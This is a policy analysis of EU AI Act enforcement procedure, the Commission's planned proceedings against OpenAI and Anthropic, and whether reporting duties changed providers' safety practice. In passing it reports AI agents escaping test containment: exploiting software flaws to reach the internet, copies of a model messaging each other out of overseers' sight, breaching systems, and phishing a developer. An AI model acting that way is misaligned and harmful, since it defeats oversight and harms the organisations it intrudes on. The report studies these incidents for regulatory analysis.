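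After opening proceedings, the Commission investigates and either closes the case by decision or sends the provider preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the provider did wrong. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for either step. The Commission cannot impose a fine without first sending preliminary findings.

The provider can then reply in writing. It has at least 21 days, counted from the working day after it receives the findings. If it received them on Monday 1 March 2027, its reply would be due on 22 March at the earliest. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that only contain evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but the provider can request an extension before the deadline expires. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

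The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings, and normally only its outside advisers can read the confidential parts. The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. A provider could therefore learn which test results the Commission relied on, but not necessarily what the panel's members said about them privately. Three weeks is little time to study a large technical file, so extensions will probably be common.

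The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Any step in the investigation, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. If an infringement ended on 31 July 2026, the Commission would have until the end of July 2031, but its questions of 6 November 2026 would move the limit to November 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036. These time limits do not settle whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct that ended before the Commission's powers began.

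A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open proceedings as early as December 2026, although the decision could slip to January. Politis noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The Commission's statement that it had only sent requests is consistent with Bloomberg's report, since it did not address what the Commission intended to do next. KultureGeek, a French technology site, dates the replies to 24 November, which must refer to the second round of questions because the companies had already answered the first by early November.

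The reported theory is that the companies failed to assess risk during internal research. This theory would let the Commission avoid the disputes over incident reports, but the Commission would still have to show that Article 55 covered the models involved. It would also have to deal with the timing, because its power to fine began on 2 August. KultureGeek reports that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. The answers could show whether any failure continued after that date.

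The case against OpenAI looks stronger on the facts. According to KultureGeek, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software to reach the internet, which points to the advanced capabilities that make a model a systemic risk. The Commission could also consider OpenAI negligent in how it handled the channel between copies of its model, which one copy rebuilt before the intrusion.

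Claude, by contrast, mostly used simple techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and it had internet access because the test was misconfigured. Anthropic could argue that this was an ordinary error by its evaluation partner, not a systemic risk. The Commission could reply that a company testing hacking agents should check for itself whether they can reach the internet.

Commitments would be a suitable tool if the Commission wanted better containment of agents rather than punishment. The Commission is not known to have evaluated either company's models, so it apparently could not yet order the companies to mitigate the risk. Since compliance orders also do not clearly cover Article 55, its main options would be to negotiate, restrict a model or pursue a fine.

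Formal proceedings would probably lead to a dispute with the US government. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and has made American dominance in AI a priority. Both companies are American, but so are most of the leading Western developers. Virkkunen told ECO that several US states were also investigating, though this might not reassure the federal government. According to EU Law Analysis, almost half of the companies with platforms under the DSA's strictest rules are not American, which is some evidence against the accusation. However, the first company the Commission fined under the DSA was X, which is American.

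### How long a case could take

The Commission opened its Digital Services Act case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028. By then, OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

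Even this may be optimistic. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the infringements as breaches of transparency duties, such as a misleading "blue checkmark" and an inadequate advertising archive. It is harder to judge whether a company assessed a risk well enough. Another part of the same case, on X's recommender systems, was still open in January 2026, when the Commission extended it.

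AliExpress is a closer comparison because the Commission found that the online marketplace had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risks. After that finding, AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission another month to decide, so the company might not know exactly what it had to change until December.

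Fines under the DSA have also been much rarer than accusations. Newman and Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*, reported 13 preliminary findings by June 2026, while the law firm Loyens & Loeff counted two fines in its 2026 overview, *The Commission takes the lead*. Some of the other cases were still pending, and companies can avoid a fine by offering commitments. The procedure has not been quick, even though the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover (European Commission, 2026) is twice that under the AI Act.

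An AI case could move faster because both companies have publicly admitted the intrusions, which leaves fewer facts to establish. But the AI Office has fewer staff than the DSA team, as Christoph points out, and no court has yet interpreted the provisions it would rely on. If the Commission wants safer testing before 2028, it will probably have to negotiate commitments, or evaluate the models and order changes, rather than wait for a fine.

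## Whether reporting changed providers' behaviour before fines were available

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, providers of systemic-risk models had to report to the AI Office, but the Commission could neither compel them to answer nor fine them. That year is the closest available test of what reporting achieves without penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission early notice of their models' intrusions, and OpenAI wrote part of a safety document to fit the Code. There is much less evidence that any company made its models safer because it had to report, and the most visible changes to releases came from the US government.

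### Three kinds of change

Reporting could affect what companies disclose, how they test and secure their models, or what they release:

| Kind of change | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosure to the Office | A provider reports an intrusion before the press finds out | Only what the Commission or the provider mentions |
| Different safety practice | A provider installs monitoring that catches agents leaving a test | Published policies, and failures that become public |
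| Different release decisions | A provider delays a model or offers it only to vetted customers | The decision, but rarely the reason |

A provider can report honestly without changing its behaviour. For example, it could send the AI Office a full account of weak safeguards and release the model anyway.

Showing that the reporting duty made AI safer requires evidence that companies changed their conduct in ways that made harm less likely, and that they would not have done so without the duty. The evidence also has to rule out expected fines and other laws as the cause.

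### How a report can have an effect without a fine

Writing a report can show a company what it has not done. For example, the Code requires signatories to define risk tiers for harmful manipulation, so whoever drafts the Framework has to find existing tiers, create new ones or admit that there are none. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its Framework, OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It sets out none for harmful manipulation and writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to assessing that risk. The full version may contain more, but OpenAI has acknowledged the gap in writing, so the Office can ask about it later.

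A false statement also becomes riskier over time. If a company exaggerated its security in a Model Report in October 2025 and the Commission later asked about it formally, the company would have to either repeat the exaggeration and risk a fine or explain why its answer differed from the report. This gives companies a reason to be accurate but also to be vague, because they are less likely to contradict a vague statement later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development.

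The Commission had also promised signatories "increased trust", but this was a weak incentive in the first year. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", so companies that had not signed apparently had little to fear either.

Expected fines are probably a better explanation for early compliance. Companies knew when fines would become possible, and monitoring systems and outside evaluations take months to arrange, so a provider that wanted to comply by 2 August 2026 had to start well before then. Christoph draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, writing that platforms took their duties more seriously once the Commission started asking questions, although none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. He gives no measurements, and the Commission could already fine platforms at that time. His comparison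 therefore suggests that companies respond to a regulator that might fine them, but not that they would respond if fines were impossible. Evidence from the AI Act's first year has the same limitation, because providers already knew that fines were coming.

### What companies told the Commission

On 11 July 2025, one day after the Code was published and before the Commission had confirmed that it was adequate, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. It was the second leading company to do so, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But a signature is only a promise to disclose, and companies could refuse to sign with few immediate consequences, as Meta did.

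The clearest public case of disclosure is the early notice that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission in July 2026, but both companies were about to publish the information anyway. OpenAI also had to expect that investigators might trace the Hugging Face intrusion to it, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. The Commission's powers were due to take effect within days. The reporting duty may therefore have affected whom the companies told, and in what order, more than whether they disclosed the incidents.

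The largest change in disclosure may be in what providers send the Office privately. If signatories followed the Code, they sent the Office unredacted Frameworks and detailed Model Reports during the year. Some might have shared part of this voluntarily, as OpenAI also works with government testing institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. But it is very unlikely that every signatory would have sent the Commission such documents without the Act. The Office could show how much changed, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many reports it received and how many arrived on time.

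The Commission's experience with copyright suggests that compulsion made a difference. Some companies had left its informal questions unanswered, but all of them replied to its formal requests of August 2026, according to Virkkunen. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, since the regulator and the subject were the same. However, it concerns a different duty from incident reporting, and some of the companies may have had until 2027 to comply for their older models. Still, it is evidence that a legal duty and informal questions are not enough for every provider.

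### Access to the most capable cyber models

In spring 2026, the EU tried to gain access to AI models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, but they responded differently:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | – | Announces Mythos and limits it to selected partners |
| First half of May | Offers the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber | Has had four or five meetings with the Commission but has not granted access |
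| 29 May to 1 June | – | Meets the Commission in San Francisco and offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| June | Limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US government has approved | Takes Mythos 5 offline after a US directive, then restores it for a small group |
| 10 September | ENISA already has OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

The reporting duty can hardly explain OpenAI's offer, although the offer looks like good evidence of the EU's influence because it came almost three months before the Commission could demand access. The Code requires signatories to send documents and use independent evaluators, but it does not require them to let EU agencies try out a model. Anthropic had the same duties as a signatory and did not make a similar offer until the end of May.

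OpenAI had other reasons to make the offer. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, presented it as a way to defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives while EU access to the most advanced models was uncertain. Anthropic had just declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, so OpenAI could look cooperative by comparison. The company also had other business with the Commission, which had said a month before OpenAI's letter that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the DSA (iTnews, *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*).

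The Commission also reminded Anthropic of its future powers. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said that once enforcement began in August, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction. If such remarks influenced Anthropic, that would be evidence that expected enforcement, rather than reporting, affected its behaviour.

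Anthropic had not granted access to Mythos when OpenAI made its offer, but it changed its position before those powers began. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for testing Mythos with selected organisations.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer, and without the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. At least part of that delay was outside Anthropic's control. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides also still had to agree on terms, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its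 Mythos model*. Then, in June, Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive that blocked its use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

The United Kingdom got access to Mythos earlier without comparable reporting rules. In May, the British AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The institute, which had technical expertise and an established relationship with Anthropic, therefore obtained more from the company than the AI Office, which could not yet enforce its reporting law. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, similarly argued in June that the AI Office should be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself, so that it would not have to rely on what developers attest.

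### Safety policies and outside testing

Companies had started to publish safety frameworks before the EU's duties applied in August 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues trace the 12 frameworks they studied to an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In November 2025, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, over half of which had announced theirs that year. This count does not show how many frameworks appeared after August, or why companies published them.

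A proper comparison would measure the same practices before and after the duties began. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from July 2025, shortly before the duties began. Researchers could repeat the mapping for 2026 to see which of the Code's measures companies had adopted since.

The evaluation of the 12 frameworks came out in December 2025, four months after the duties began. It uses different criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it cannot serve as the second half of that comparison. Some of its criteria nevertheless resemble parts of the Code:

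| What the Code asks for | What Stelling and colleagues found in the public frameworks |
|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers and a justified limit on acceptable risk | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate |
| A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor risk management (a suggested arrangement) | Eight of 12 companies scored 0% |
| Internal auditors or similar staff to check the work (also suggested) | Seven of 12 companies scored 0% |
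| A changelog with reasons for each revision | Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap was not due to a lack of known methods. But the scores do not measure compliance with the Code. They are based only on public documents, while signatories have to send the Office their full Frameworks. They also reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

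Comparing signatories with Meta, which did not sign the Code, is one way to look for an effect. Meta scored 15% on the governance part of the evaluation. Five signatories scored higher: Anthropic (49%), OpenAI (35%), Microsoft (25%), Amazon (21%) and xAI (16%). Google DeepMind, also a signatory, scored 12%. Even a larger gap would not establish that signing improved governance, because companies with more developed safety policies may find it easier to sign, and the comparison includes only one large non-signatory.

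#### OpenAI's framework and California's law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is better evidence that EU rules changed what a company wrote, though it shows California's influence just as clearly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. California could therefore fine companies for violating their frameworks before the EU's power to issue fines began.

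OpenAI uses the same document for the AI Act and California's law, but some passages come from only one of them. The document's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Both passages come from California's definition of catastrophic risk and have no counterpart in the AI Act.

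Harmful manipulation, by contrast, is a risk named in the Code but not in California's definition, so OpenAI probably included it in the document because of the EU. It is less clear that OpenAI did anything new about the risk, since it calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it.

OpenAI claims a broader effect. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, says the company has strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework. But many of its examples are older than the duties. It mentions tests and system cards that OpenAI has produced "for years", and the company's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. OpenAI also had an interest in appearing compliant that week. The statement is fair evidence that OpenAI adapted existing work to the Code,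 but weak evidence that the Code caused the work.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had the highest score in the December evaluation. At the time, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, six months into the year without enforcement, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

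The new policy committed Anthropic to less than before, but it also promised more explanation through regular Risk Reports. A reporting duty might encourage companies to replace commitments with disclosure, because a company can satisfy the duty by describing a risk that it previously promised to avoid. There is no evidence that the EU rules caused Anthropic's change, but they did not prevent it.

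After the rewrite, Anthropic was still bound by the Code, which bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and might accept an additional risk because competitors' models already pose a similar one. The AI Office discussed clauses that allow this, known as "marginal-risk" clauses, with signatories on 17 July 2026. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office said companies could use them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

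At the same meeting, the Office explained that companies could analyse how people use a model as part of their monitoring after release. Reporting may be more likely to change practice through these conversations than through the documents alone. A company can explain its method, hear officials' objections and revise it before anyone mentions a fine. But the meeting took place two weeks before enforcement began, and an official's expectation is not evidence that companies met it.

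#### External testing

It is difficult to tell whether companies used more external testing because of the Code. In the December evaluation, Anthropic scored 75% on outside audit and review because it had committed to a third-party compliance review about once a year. The review covered whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether these reduced risk. OpenAI scored 50% for plans to have outsiders test its safeguards and security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited and that no standardised audits existed.

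Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments suggests that reports to the AI Office could do most to change practices the public cannot see. The 2025 supplement cites a study in which companies did best on commitments such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Customers and journalists can notice a missing watermark, but they cannot inspect a company's internal security, so the Office may be the only outsider that learns about it. The Office was still asking companies about security and external testing in August 2026.

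### Release decisions

The clearest changes to releases during the year came in June 2026, when the US government insisted on them. O'Brien reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic took two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline days after announcing them. On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 had by then been unavailable for two weeks.

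These decisions show why the EU should not be credited with every cautious release. OpenAI said it released Sol gradually because of the model's new capabilities and the uncertainty about its risks. It also said that the government had asked for the restriction and that such a process should not become the long-term default. A European observer who saw only the gradual release might have thought that the company was following the Code.

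Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, but within weeks the administration had changed what two leading companies sold. Unlike the US government, the Commission could not threaten immediate consequences, and it had received reports for almost a year without any comparable public result.

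Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April, before the June restrictions. The company had warned that the model was good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit, so the obvious explanation for the limit is its own assessment of the danger. It may also have documented that assessment for the AI Office, but it would have needed to make it even without the Act.

No provider is publicly known to have delayed, restricted or withdrawn a model because of something it had to report to the AI Office. Such a case could easily remain secret. If an official's question about a draft report led a company to postpone a release by two weeks, for example, customers would see only a later date. Reporting may therefore have had small effects, but no known case supports the claim that it determined which models reached the market.

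### Whether the risk fell

Serious failures continued until the end of the year before enforcement began. They included agents using a German wiki as a message board, the intrusion at Hugging Face and the three breaches by Claude. OpenAI's monitoring was apparently not good enough to catch the messages between copies of its model, whatever the company had written about monitoring in its reports.

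The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with the same generation of models. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, writes that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it created fake identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic and contained the incident within about an hour. Its quick response shows that close monitoring of a cyber test can work, but it is not a direct measure of OpenAI's failure, because outgoing traffic may be easier to detect than messages inside a company's own systems.

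Reporting may still have reduced risk despite these incidents. Models became more capable during the year and companies gave agents more freedom, so there might have been more incidents without the EU rules. Better detection can also increase the number of known incidents. Anthropic, for example, found the breaches it disclosed only because it searched its past tests.

To measure the effect on risk, the Office would need to know how many incidents occurred per test and how long companies took to notice them. Suppose a company found four escapes in 100,000 agent tests in 2025 and six in 300,000 in 2026. The number of escapes would have risen by half, but the rate would have fallen from four to two per 100,000. Incident reports give the Office the number of escapes that meet the threshold, but not the number of tests.

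Providers can also change their behaviour without reducing risk much. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and told reporters that he found no risks beyond those of other public models. If he was right, taking Fable 5 offline did not make anyone much safer. If a company delayed a model because of the AI Office, there would be the same question of whether the delay reduced risk.

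### Australia and the later pauses

In July, OpenAI gave the Commission early notice of an incident, but it was slow to tell Australia about access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The difference might be because the EU had a reporting duty and an office to receive the report, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of a legal duty from the circumstances of each incident. The Australian delay also came after EU fines had become available, so it is not evidence about the year without enforcement.

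The pauses in model training and testing in August and September 2026 also came too late to show what reporting achieves without fines. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

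The AI Office's first formal requests cannot have caused OpenAI's first pause, because the Office sent them on 24 August, six days after the report of the pause. The EU's powers had just begun, and the companies may have expected questions from Brussels, but they had more immediate reasons to stop. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and continuing the same work could have caused another intrusion. Wright describes OpenAI's August pause as a response to cybersecurity concerns. He also notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a financial reason to avoid further accidents.

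The pauses also concerned training and testing, and it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to those activities. If the EU had caused the pauses, there would probably be some evidence, such as a pause that followed a specific question from the Office or a commitment that the Commission had made binding. No such evidence is public. The companies' answers to the Commission's November questions might contain some, but they are confidential.
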